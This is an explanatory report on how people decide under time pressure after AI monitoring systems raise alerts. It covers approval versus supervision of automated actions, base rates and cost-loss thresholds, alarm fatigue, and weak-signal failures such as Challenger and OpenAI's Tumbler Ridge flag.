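# Human decisions under time pressure when an AI system flags a growing disruption

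## From a machine's alert to a leader's decision

Hospitals, power companies and corporate IT departments use software to monitor for trouble around the clock. Much of this software now relies on machine learning. It has learned from past records which patterns tend to come before harm, rather than being given a rule by an engineer, such as a maximum temperature. When it finds one of those patterns in live data, it raises an AI alert, which is a warning that something harmful is happening or is likely. Somebody still has to check the alert and decide what to do. When the event threatens to stop an organisation's normal work (a disruption, whatever its cause), that person is often someone senior who does not normally look at the system's screen.

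On hospital wards, the harm is a patient's sudden decline. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested a system that combines 97 pieces of information about a patient, including age, breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, into a score from 0 to 100. The score reflects the risk that the patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and the software updates it as staff record new observations. The median lead time, which is the interval between a warning and the harm it warns of, was 16 hours with an alert threshold of 93 and 5 hours with a threshold of 97. At the lower threshold, the middle half of lead times ranged from 1 to 68 hours, so a nurse cannot tell from the alert whether the ward has an hour to respond or nearly three days. The lower threshold also produces more false alarms, which are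 alerts for patients who do not decline.

In computer security, a single odd event, such as a login at three in the morning, proves little. Microsoft's security product Defender XDR combines signals from laptops, user accounts, email and cloud applications into one high-confidence incident, then identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls.

*Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) describes a March afternoon when a camera in an Arizona forest picked up what looked like smoke. Human analysts ruled out cloud and dust, then told the state's forest service and its largest electric utility, and firefighters contained the blaze before it passed seven acres. A meteorologist at the utility said the cameras spotted fires about 45 minutes before the first emergency call, on average. According to Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires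 before 911 calls* (2026), one camera network alerted officials to more than 900 new fires in California in a single year before any member of the public reported them. But Patrick Roberts, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, told Pineda and Peterson that even after a correct detection, people still have to decide whether to send help, where to send it and whether to think about evacuation.

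### Approving an action and supervising a system

Some systems only warn. Others can also act, for example by cutting a computer off from the network or closing a valve. Two arrangements are common for systems that act. When a human is in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Under supervision, which engineers often call "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or undo what it does.

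Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate and the supervisor to a switch. The practical test is whether the action goes ahead if the person does nothing, which it does with a switch but not with a gate. An older, influential scale of automation treats this difference as one more step, from level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, to level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind at that point. This seems right for crisis planning, because the person who should respond may be asleep or in another meeting. They also count a required signature as a gate, however routine it has become.

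Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes both approaches in one product. Under the "semi" setting, certain actions against a suspicious file wait for approval and lapse after seven days as if someone had rejected them. Under the "full" setting, the software acts at once and staff can reverse the action later. Microsoft recommends full automation because customers who used it had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than customers on lower settings. This is the company's own figure, and the two groups of customers may have differed in other ways. Even the "semi" setting lets the product contain an attack without manual approval, according to Microsoft's current configuration guide. One such containment step, offered as a preview, isolates a compromised device for a limited time and affects only devices involved in the incident. An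 executive who hears about an intrusion may therefore have to decide whether to keep, widen or undo what the software has already done.

Official advice leans towards requiring human approval where a mistake could injure people. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies, covers the equipment that runs dams, power plants and traffic systems. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of this equipment unless a human is in the loop, and warns that problems can worsen before operators notice them. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated human approval as the current default, and many expected a gradual shift towards supervision. One interviewee wanted people in the energy industry to be in the loop at first and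 step back as confidence in the system grew. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests varying the arrangement according to the stakes, with approval reserved for decisions that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation it meant someone who prevents unintended harm, in machine learning someone whose responses help to train the system, and in the debate on autonomous weapons someone who authorises a consequential action. Only the weapons usage matches the strict sense of approval before action. This is one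 reason two managers can agree that their company keeps a human in the loop and mean different things.

### The stages between onset and action

Five stages separate the start of an event from an organisation's response. Detection lasts from the start of the event until a person or a machine registers a sign of it. In triage, someone checks whether the sign is real and how serious it looks. In escalation, the problem passes to people with more authority. In deliberation, those people weigh the options and choose one, and in execution, the organisation carries out the choice. In the Arizona fire, the camera detected the fire, and the analysts triaged the sign and escalated the problem by calling the forest service and the utility.

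Other fields divide the work in similar ways. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* describes hospital rapid response systems as having two limbs, one that detects patients at risk and another that brings treatment to them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a finer division to estimate how often plant staff will fail at a task. Its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* breaks a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams. Failure in any one of these generally causes the whole action to fail. The NRC divides the action by the kind of mental work involved, whereas the five stages here divide it by time. In both schemes, a later failure can defeat the response even if detection was good.

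Decision time is the time from the first alert to a decision by someone with authority to act. It includes triage, escalation and deliberation, but not detection or execution. An organisation has to fit both decision time and execution within the lead time. If they take longer, the response comes too late to prevent the harm, even if the alert was accurate.

Disaster researchers have measured something very close to decision time, which Sorensen and Mileti (2018), in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation*, call "issuance time". It runs from the moment an organisation learns of a threat to its decision to warn the public. They studied the Oroville Dam in California, where in February 2017 officials evacuated parts of three counties because the emergency spillway might fail, though it held. They found that the delay was longer because officials lacked hazard maps,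 planning scenarios, decision aids and pre-written warning messages, none of which an earlier alert would have provided. Delays can also vary widely between organisations that receive the danger signal from the same source. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat* compared how long local officials waited to issue evacuation warnings after the US National Hurricane Center had issued a watch or warning. The delays spread over 85 hours, though the great majority fell within a 40-hour window, and nearly 30% of jurisdictions acted before the Center had issued a hurricane warning. Both studies concern slow threats and human forecasters, so these times do not apply to a cyberattack, but they do suggest that when a warning arrives does little to determine when the decision will come.

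### A distribution company's timeline

An invented example illustrates how long the stages can take. An intruder gets into the order system of a distribution company that supplies pharmacies from several warehouses. Under the old arrangement, an hour passes before a warehouse supervisor reports that the order screens are misbehaving. The report takes another 90 minutes to get from the IT desk to the chief operating officer, who spends 45 minutes with colleagues before deciding to disconnect the system. The company takes 195 minutes in total from onset to decision.

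The company now installs an AI monitoring system, which flags a possible intrusion after 10 minutes. Nothing else changes.

| Minutes | Before | AI alert | AI alert, with false alarms to sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Triage | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Escalation | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Deliberation | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Onset to decision | 195 | 145 | 165 |
| Decision time (from first alert) | 135 | 135 | 155 |

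Detection is 83% faster, but the total falls only from 195 to 145 minutes, about 26%. Even instant detection would save at most 60 of the 195 minutes, or 31%. The middle column also leaves out the extra time needed to sort alerts. A supervisor's report of misbehaving screens needs little sorting, whereas a monitoring system raises false alarms that an analyst has to work through. If that adds 20 minutes, the total is 165 and the saving shrinks to about 15%. Halving the escalation stage would have saved 45 minutes, or 23%, without AI.

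The last row of the table shows that decision time, measured from the first alert, rose by 20 minutes. A manager who tracks only that figure would conclude that the new system made the company slower, while a vendor who quotes only detection would report an 83% improvement. Measuring the whole interval from onset is fairer but harder, because someone has to work out afterwards when the intrusion began.

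Whether saving 30 minutes matters depends on when the harm occurs. Suppose the intruder starts to encrypt the company's files 240 minutes after getting in, and that disconnecting the warehouses safely takes an hour. Under the old arrangement, the company finishes 15 minutes too late. With the AI alert, even allowing for false alarms, it finishes 15 minutes early. If the encryption started more than 15 minutes sooner, the company would finish too late under either arrangement.

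The weakest assumption in the table is that escalation and deliberation take as long after an alert at minute 10 as after one at minute 60. At minute 10 the screens still work, nobody has complained, and the only evidence may be one line on an analyst's display. People may pass such a warning upwards more slowly or argue about it for longer, or they may move faster because they trust the system. Only measurements from real organisations can show which happens.

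### What makes an executive's decision different

The analyst at the distribution company only has to decide whether the alert is real and which machine to take off the network. A written procedure probably covers both decisions, and if the analyst isolates the wrong laptop, its owner loses an hour.

The chief operating officer is choosing between harms. Disconnecting the order system may stop the intruder, but it will certainly stop deliveries to pharmacies. Warehouse staff will have to switch to paper, drivers will have to wait, and customers will have to look for medicine elsewhere. Much of this is hard to reverse. The company can reconnect the system the next morning, but it cannot undo the missed deliveries or withdraw a public statement once customers have read it.

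Nikita Saran, who manages crises at Microsoft, sets a similar threshold in DRJ's *When an Incident Becomes a Crisis*. She says an incident becomes a crisis when the trade-offs exceed the authority of operational staff, or when outside obligations such as a duty to notify a regulator come into force. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a research finding, but she gives a good example. When a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, airlines and hospitals had to make executive decisions about keeping services running before engineers fully understood the technical cause.

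Four questions written for armed forces help sort these decisions. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Dennis Phua suggests that before acting on an AI warning, leaders ask whether others will see the response, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments that are hard to unwind, and whether it narrows later options. At the distribution company, collecting more logs raises no difficulty on any of these questions, while shutting the warehouses raises difficulties on nearly all of them.

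Phua's larger worry is that leaders often need less confidence to act than to understand a situation, so a warning can push them into precautions before they know what they are looking at, and those precautions then change the situation. He is writing about rival states, but the point also applies to an intruder, who may notice the company's response and speed up. It hardly applies to a wildfire or a failing pump, which will not react to being watched. He does not recommend waiting as a rule, since in some crises delay is the greater danger.

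Three questions remain for the operating officer and anyone planning for such a night. What does a leader need to know about the alert and the situation before deciding? In practice, does an AI warning lead to earlier decisions, or only to earlier detection? And where does human judgement add something that the software and a written procedure could not?

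## When an alert is reliable enough to act on

Before the chief operating officer can weigh a shutdown, someone has to estimate how likely the alert is to be real. That depends partly on how well the monitoring system distinguishes intrusions from ordinary activity, and partly on how rare intrusions are. The probability needed to justify acting also varies with the response, and is lower for responses that would do less harm if the alert were false.

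### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alert is a hit if there is a real event behind it and a false alarm if there isn't. A real event that sets off no alert is a miss. Warning systems produce both misses and false alarms because harmful and harmless cases often look alike. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure, which doctors measure to look for glaucoma. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and alarm some healthy patients. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches more disease but alarms more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse.

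This approach is called signal detection theory. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists later adopted it. Swets and his co-authors also apply it to breast screening. If radiologists recall women with at least a 5% probability of cancer, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly recall 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a 2% threshold, they would find 95 of the cancers but recall 50 of the healthy women. Because far more healthy women than women with cancer are screened, the extra false alarms outnumber the extra cancers found by much more than these percentages suggest.

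Moving the alert threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa. Reducing both requires evidence that better separates real disruptions from normal conditions. A hit rate therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. In safety work, designers usually accept many false alarms to miss very few real events, a policy that *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the "fail-safe approach".

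### How often an alert is real

Suppose one in 200 episodes of unusual activity on the distribution company's network is a real intrusion (the base rate). The monitoring system flags 90% of real intrusions (its sensitivity) and 5% of harmless episodes (its false-alarm rate). Out of 4,000 episodes, 20 are real, and the system flags 18 of them. It also flags 199 of the 3,980 harmless ones. Of the 217 alerts the analyst sees, 18, or about 8.3%, are real. This share is the positive predictive value.

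Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting cases. The probability that an alert is real equals the probability of a real event that sets off an alert, divided by the probability of an alert from any cause:

Positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

= (0.005 × 0.90) ÷ [(0.005 × 0.90) + (0.995 × 0.05)] = 0.0045 ÷ 0.05425 ≈ 0.083

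The 5% false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, not the share of alerts that are false, which here is nearly 92%. Catching every intrusion would raise the predictive value only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 31%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a harder case, an imaginary small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a system that detected every intrusion would have to raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, about 2% would be real. Current products often group related records into a single incident before alerting anyone, which changes the base rate, but the same arithmetic applies to incidents.

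The absence of an alert is much more reliable than an alert. Of the 3,783 episodes that set off no alert at the distribution company, only two are real intrusions. This is mostly because real intrusions are rare, and 199 in 200 episodes would be harmless even if the company had no monitoring system.

### Comparing the cost of acting with the loss

Suppose an intrusion would cost the company *L*, say 4 million, if nobody stopped it. If the probability of a real intrusion is *p*, doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Acting avoids that loss but costs *C*, whether or not the intrusion is real. Acting is therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*, which is known as the cost-loss rule.

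The rule is well established in weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, traces it to papers from 1952 and 1977 and uses it to assess the value of forecasts for people with very different needs. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% forecast chance of rain. People should then take a precaution only if it costs less than a tenth of their possible loss, so the right response to the same forecast can differ from person to person.

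The distribution company could respond to the same alert in two ways. Suspending remote logins and disconnecting its backup copies would cost 200,000 in overtime and late orders, so the threshold for this precaution is 200,000 ÷ 4 million, or 5%. Shutting down the order system would cost 1.5 million, so its threshold is 37.5%. At a probability of 8.3%, the average loss from doing nothing is about 332,000, more than the cost of the precaution but much less than the cost of the shutdown. The company takes the precaution and checks the alert before shutting anything down.

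For the check, an analyst might examine the suspect computer with a separate tool. Suppose this turns up something suspicious in 80% of real intrusions and 8% of harmless episodes. A suspicious finding is ten times as common in real intrusions, so its likelihood ratio is 10. After the alert, the odds of a real intrusion were 18 to 199. If the analyst finds something suspicious, multiplying these odds by 10 gives 180 to 199, a probability of about 47%, which is above the threshold for a shutdown. If the analyst finds nothing, the probability drops to about 1.9%, and the company can lift the precaution.

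The multiplication works only if the check uses independent evidence. An analyst who rereads the log entry that triggered the alert learns almost nothing new, and Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice distorts the estimate.

They also give a formula for how strong the evidence must be to justify an action, which a company can work out before any alert arrives. It multiplies the odds against an intrusion by what the action wastes if there is no intrusion, divided by what it saves if there is one. In the company's case, the precaution wastes 200,000 or saves 3.8 million, so it requires a likelihood ratio of 199 × 0.2 ÷ 3.8, or about 10.5. The shutdown requires about 119. The alert alone has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%), and the alert with a suspicious finding has a likelihood ratio of 180.

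This reasoning unrealistically assumes that each action averts the whole loss and that waiting costs nothing. Nobody would need the shutdown if the precaution averted the whole 4 million, and the company could finish its check before taking either action if waiting cost nothing.

Suppose instead that the precaution protects only half of the 4 million. Its threshold doubles to 10%, so an 8.3% alert no longer justifies it. The precaution is worth taking on the alert alone only if it protects at least about 60% of the loss, or 2.4 million. At that level, a shutdown could save only the remaining 1.6 million, and its threshold would rise to about 94%. A 47% probability would then justify a shutdown only if the check also showed that the precaution was failing. The operating officer has to recalculate the thresholds after each step, using the loss that can still be avoided.

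### When waiting is costly

Horvitz and Seiver, in *Time-Critical Action*, define the expected cost of delayed action as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. They developed the idea through work on trauma care and on fault displays at NASA's Mission Control. For a bleeding patient, this loss grows every minute. In other emergencies it stays near zero until a deadline and then jumps, and often nobody knows when the deadline is.

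Encryption by an intruder is a deadline of this kind. In the company's timeline, staff finished disconnecting the warehouses 15 minutes before the encryption would have started. A check that added 10 minutes would have done no harm, but one that added 30 would have lost most of the benefit of the early alert.

Whether the company should check before taking the precaution depends on how likely a real intruder is to strike during the check. With the same figures, suppose again that the precaution averts the whole loss, and that no intruder will strike before the check is finished. Checking first, and taking the precaution only after a suspicious finding, costs the company about 94,000 on average, including losses from intrusions that the check misses. Taking the precaution at once costs 200,000, so the company should check first. This advantage shrinks as the risk of an early strike rises.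 If a real intruder has more than about a 42% chance of striking before the check is finished, taking the precaution immediately is cheaper.

Urgency does not justify the shutdown in the same way. Even if a real intruder were certain to strike during the check, an 8.3% chance that the alert is real puts the expected loss at only 332,000, while the shutdown costs 1.5 million. Time pressure is a good reason to take cheap steps early, but not to take a very expensive one before anyone has checked the alert.

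*From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on warnings of abrupt change, points out that an action with benefits and no drawbacks needs no warning, because people should take it anyway.

Engineers have begun to build the choice between acting and waiting into warning systems. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, treat closing a bridge as a decision its manager faces repeatedly. Keeping the bridge open for another period risks a collapse, but it also brings new sensor data and lets the manager close the bridge later. Their method simulates future readings, estimates the cost of each option, and resets the warning threshold whenever new data arrive. In two case studies, one on a fracturing steel member and one on cable failure, it triggered warnings before severe consequences occurred. The method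 depends on a good model of how a bridge deteriorates. A company has no comparable model of an intruder, who can change plans, but it can still consider whether the evidence it would gain in the next hour justifies the risk of waiting.

### Three hospital warning scores compared

Hospitals also have to choose between early warnings and reliable ones, and they have enough patients to measure the trade-off. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven sites in one US health system. In 4.6% of stays, the patient died on a ward or went from a ward to intensive care.

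One of the six was eCART, the machine-learning score that Churpek and colleagues tested. Another, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), adds up points for vital signs, and a nurse can work it out by hand. The Epic Deterioration Index is an AI score from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. To compare the scores fairly, the researchers set the high-risk thresholds so that false-alarm rates were nearly the same, and the moderate-risk thresholds so that each score caught about the same share of events.

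| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Patients flagged | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk: eCART 97 | 42.5% | 23.3% | 12.9% | 11 hours |
| High risk: NEWS 7 | 31.5% | 19.1% | 14.2% | 8 hours |
| High risk: Epic 54 | 24.2% | 14.5% | 10.5% | 1 hour |
| Moderate risk: eCART 94 | 52.2% | 17.3% | 20.3% | 22 hours |
| Moderate risk: NEWS 5 | 51.5% | 9.5% | 31.8% | 31 hours |
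| Moderate risk: Epic 41 | 50.7% | 6.3% | 33.5% | 31 hours |

The sensitivity and predictive value refer to single readings and events within the next 24 hours. Even with the best score at its stricter threshold, more than three-quarters of high readings were not followed by a death or transfer in that time. An eCART score of 97 does not mean a 97% risk, so nobody should put the raw score into the cost-loss rule. The simple NEWS score had a higher predictive value than the Epic index at both thresholds, which is a reason to compare an AI system with the simple method it would replace.

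Lead time can be misleading on its own. At the moderate threshold, the Epic index gave a median lead time of 31 hours, longer than eCART's, but it flagged a third of all patients to do so. At the high threshold, its median was one hour, partly because it missed 46% of the patients who deteriorated and the researchers counted them as having no lead time.

Lowering the eCART threshold from 97 to 94 doubled the median lead time. The lower threshold also flagged 27,079 more patients and caught 1,278 more deteriorations, about one for every 21 extra patients flagged. That rate may be high enough to justify taking another set of vital signs but too low to justify an intensive care bed.

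There are reasons to be cautious about eCART's lead. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for eCART. The researchers calculated eCART scores afterwards from stored records, while the Epic scores ran live, so staff may have seen the Epic scores and prevented some of the events they predicted. The ranking also depends on whether one counts readings or patients. At the high threshold, 27% of the patients eCART flagged deteriorated, compared with 22% for NEWS and 24% for Epic. The study did not establish how many of these patients staff already knew were in danger, or whether anyone treated them sooner.

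### How false alarms change behaviour

The cost-loss rule assumes that the analyst gives the 217th alert the same attention as the first. People who hear many false alarms often respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue or the "cry wolf" effect. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which means responding to a warning system's alarms, from reliance, which means trusting the system enough to get on with other work when there is no alarm. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance.

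False alarms can damage both compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting that silence means nothing is wrong). In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some worked without help, and others had a spoken alarm. When the alarm was perfect, students responded to a true alarm in 0.41 seconds. When it gave 32 false alarms alongside 40 true ones, they took 1.69 seconds. Students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds, so the unreliable alarm was worse for response time than none. Students responded in 0.37 seconds to an alarm that missed most failures but never gave a false alarm, so the misses did not harm compliance.

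The students whose system gave false alarms also steered worse while the alarm was silent than those with the perfect system. They seem to have kept checking the gauge, although their alarm never missed a failure. The groups were small and the task was artificial, but *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found a similar pattern with alarms that made both kinds of error. In that study, 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". In the groups that tested reliance on green cues, those cues were right 90% of the time. Students trusted them when 95% of red cues were right, but gave them no weight when only 75% of red cues were right. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no clear effect on how students responded to red ones. On average, students did worse than they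 would have by always following the cues.

At the distribution company, only 8.3% of alerts are real, a much lower share than in either experiment. If its analysts behave like these students, they will be slow to act on the 18 real alerts and spend time searching systems that have raised no alert.

Evidence from real workplaces is less gloomy. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied 495 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not ignore true ones or respond to them later. Controllers can see the traffic for themselves, and they had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. This probably explains much of the difference, since a security analyst may have no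 other view of the intruder. Laboratory results vary too. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

A decision not to act on an alert can also be good judgement. In *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025) followed 830 patients at a Korean hospital whom an AI system had flagged as at high risk of cardiac arrest. Doctors intervened in 59% of cases and only observed the other patients, who died much less often. Part of that gap arises because formal decisions to forgo life support counted as interventions. Even so, the doctors seem to have sorted the alerts using factors the software did not measure, such as frailty and whether the patient could walk.

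Sorting and fatigue can look the same because many alerts lead to no action in both cases. A manager can tell them apart by timing the responses to true alerts, as Wickens and his co-authors did. Only 18 of every 217 alerts at the distribution company are true, so it would probably have to plant test intrusions to time enough responses.

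## Why organisations notice weak signals and do not act

The alerts at the distribution company are usually wrong, but the analyst knows how often. Many other warnings have no known error rate. A weak signal is early, ambiguous evidence of a change that has not yet shown its full effect, such as a chatbot user's messages turning violent. Organisations often record such evidence, discuss it and do nothing. If harm follows, outsiders ask how anyone could have missed it. Three well-known books and articles give different answers, and each suggests a different remedy.

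### Three explanations

In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), the management scholar Igor Ansoff observed that the 1973 oil crisis surprised large firms even though forecasts of Arab action were public and some of the surprised managers had them on their desks. He blamed the firms' strategic planning, which needed specific information about a threat and its likely effects. Early signals are too vague for this kind of planning, but a firm that waits for specific information may have no time left to respond.

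Firms that think they must either respond fully or not at all will usually do nothing. Ansoff proposed matching the response to the strength of the signal. He set out five levels of knowledge. At the lowest, managers sense only that some threat is coming. They then learn its source, its shape, which responses are possible, and finally what those responses would achieve. A firm at the lowest level can watch more closely and examine its own weaknesses. Once it knows the source, it can make itself more flexible, for instance by finding a second supplier. It acts directly against the threat only when it knows much more.

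The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages. In one, sent that September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships lay in each. The message now looks like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and the request did not stand out. On the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft. The officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

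In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Wohlstetter called evidence of a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it noise. She concluded that the Americans had plenty of signals but too much noise to pick them out. Offices in Washington and Hawaii also held different pieces of the evidence, and nobody saw them all together. Collecting more information would not have solved this, and might have made it worse.

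*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how engineers came to accept repeated damage to rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after the seals in one booster joint failed. Engineers had found damage to a seal as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Vaughan showed that they analysed each new case, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Each safe return seemed to confirm that judgement, and they came to expect damage that had once surprised them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule for it to happen, because the engineers were following NASA's own procedures for accepting risk.

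On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold. Their evidence was mixed. The worst leak of hot gas past a seal had happened on the coldest flight, but there had also been a leak on one of the warmest. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew it.

### Signals look clearer afterwards

All three authors already knew the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff measured how such knowledge affects judgement. He gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as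 if they did not know the outcome, and the bias persisted.

Hindsight also changes how people assign blame. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a bridge. About a quarter of the people who decided in advance wanted the precaution. More than half of those who learned that a flood had happened judged the city negligent for not taking it.

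Wohlstetter recognised the problem of hindsight, and wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Her account still relies on hindsight, because only the attack made it possible to sort the messages into signals and noise. The historian David Kahn later argued that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he is right, the Americans had too little relevant information to foresee the attack, however well they sorted it.

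Vaughan's account is better supported because she reconstructed what the engineers knew flight by flight. The presidential commission on the accident found heat damage to seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The engineers did not make this comparison the night before the launch. They concentrated on flights with damage and left out most of those without, so they did not see the link with temperature, although the data existed. However, Vaughan's study begins with a disaster, so it cannot show how often people rightly accept a small anomaly.

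The same objection applies to Ansoff's forecasts, since managers also receive forecasts of crises that never arrive. It applies less to his remedy of watching more closely. This takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if most weak signals come to nothing, for the same reason that the distribution company could justify a precaution on an alert that did not justify a shutdown.

Surveys that ask executives about missed warnings need careful interpretation. Suppose nearly every executive in such a survey said their firm had missed warning signs. That result would benefit a sponsor that sold crisis services, but it would be hard to interpret even if a neutral pollster ran the survey. Executives can call a sign "missed" once they know which crisis followed it, and they have less reason to remember similar signs that led nowhere. Their answers therefore could not show how often acting on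 those warnings would have been sensible.

A case history is fairer when its writers separate what people knew at the time from what they learned later, and check how many similar cases came to nothing.

### The Tumbler Ridge warning

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought her writing pointed to possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

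On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that human reviewers had examined the account after the automated flag and had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

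The company also had reasons for setting a high threshold for alerting the police. It told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the company's view that alerting the police more widely could do unintended harm. These objections are serious for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Many people write violent fiction or describe frightening thoughts, and some might stop confiding in anyone if they expected the police to call. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, also warned against making police reports the main answer and argued for more openness from AI companies.

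But eight deaths are so much worse than a needless police visit that even a small probability of an attack could justify a report. That probability depends on how many users write comparable things and never hurt anyone. Neither O'Leary's letter nor the safety policy that OpenAI published in April 2026 includes that number. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether a looser rule would have led to ten or ten thousand extra visits for each real attacker.

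A rule that requires a threat to be "imminent" will also exclude many early warnings, however accurate they are. The attack came eight months after the flag, so in the ordinary sense of the word it was probably not imminent in June 2025. Ansoff described this trap, in which an organisation waits for better evidence that tends to arrive too late.

#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may not reveal the target, means and timing of an attack to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new rules, she said, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

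OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process as of that April. Automated tools look for possible violations, and trained staff read the flagged conversation with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. The staff pass a limited number of cases to a deeper investigation that assesses the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI still describes its test for telling the police as an "imminent and credible risk", so the change is in what evidence can satisfy the test.

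It is unclear when the new criteria took effect. In a letter dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary placed the work with outside experts "several months ago", which could mean before the attack. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, asked for the exact date and got no answer. If the criteria changed before February, OpenAI might have caught this case by applying them to accounts it had already reviewed. Canada's AI minister said in March that the company would now recheck earlier cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

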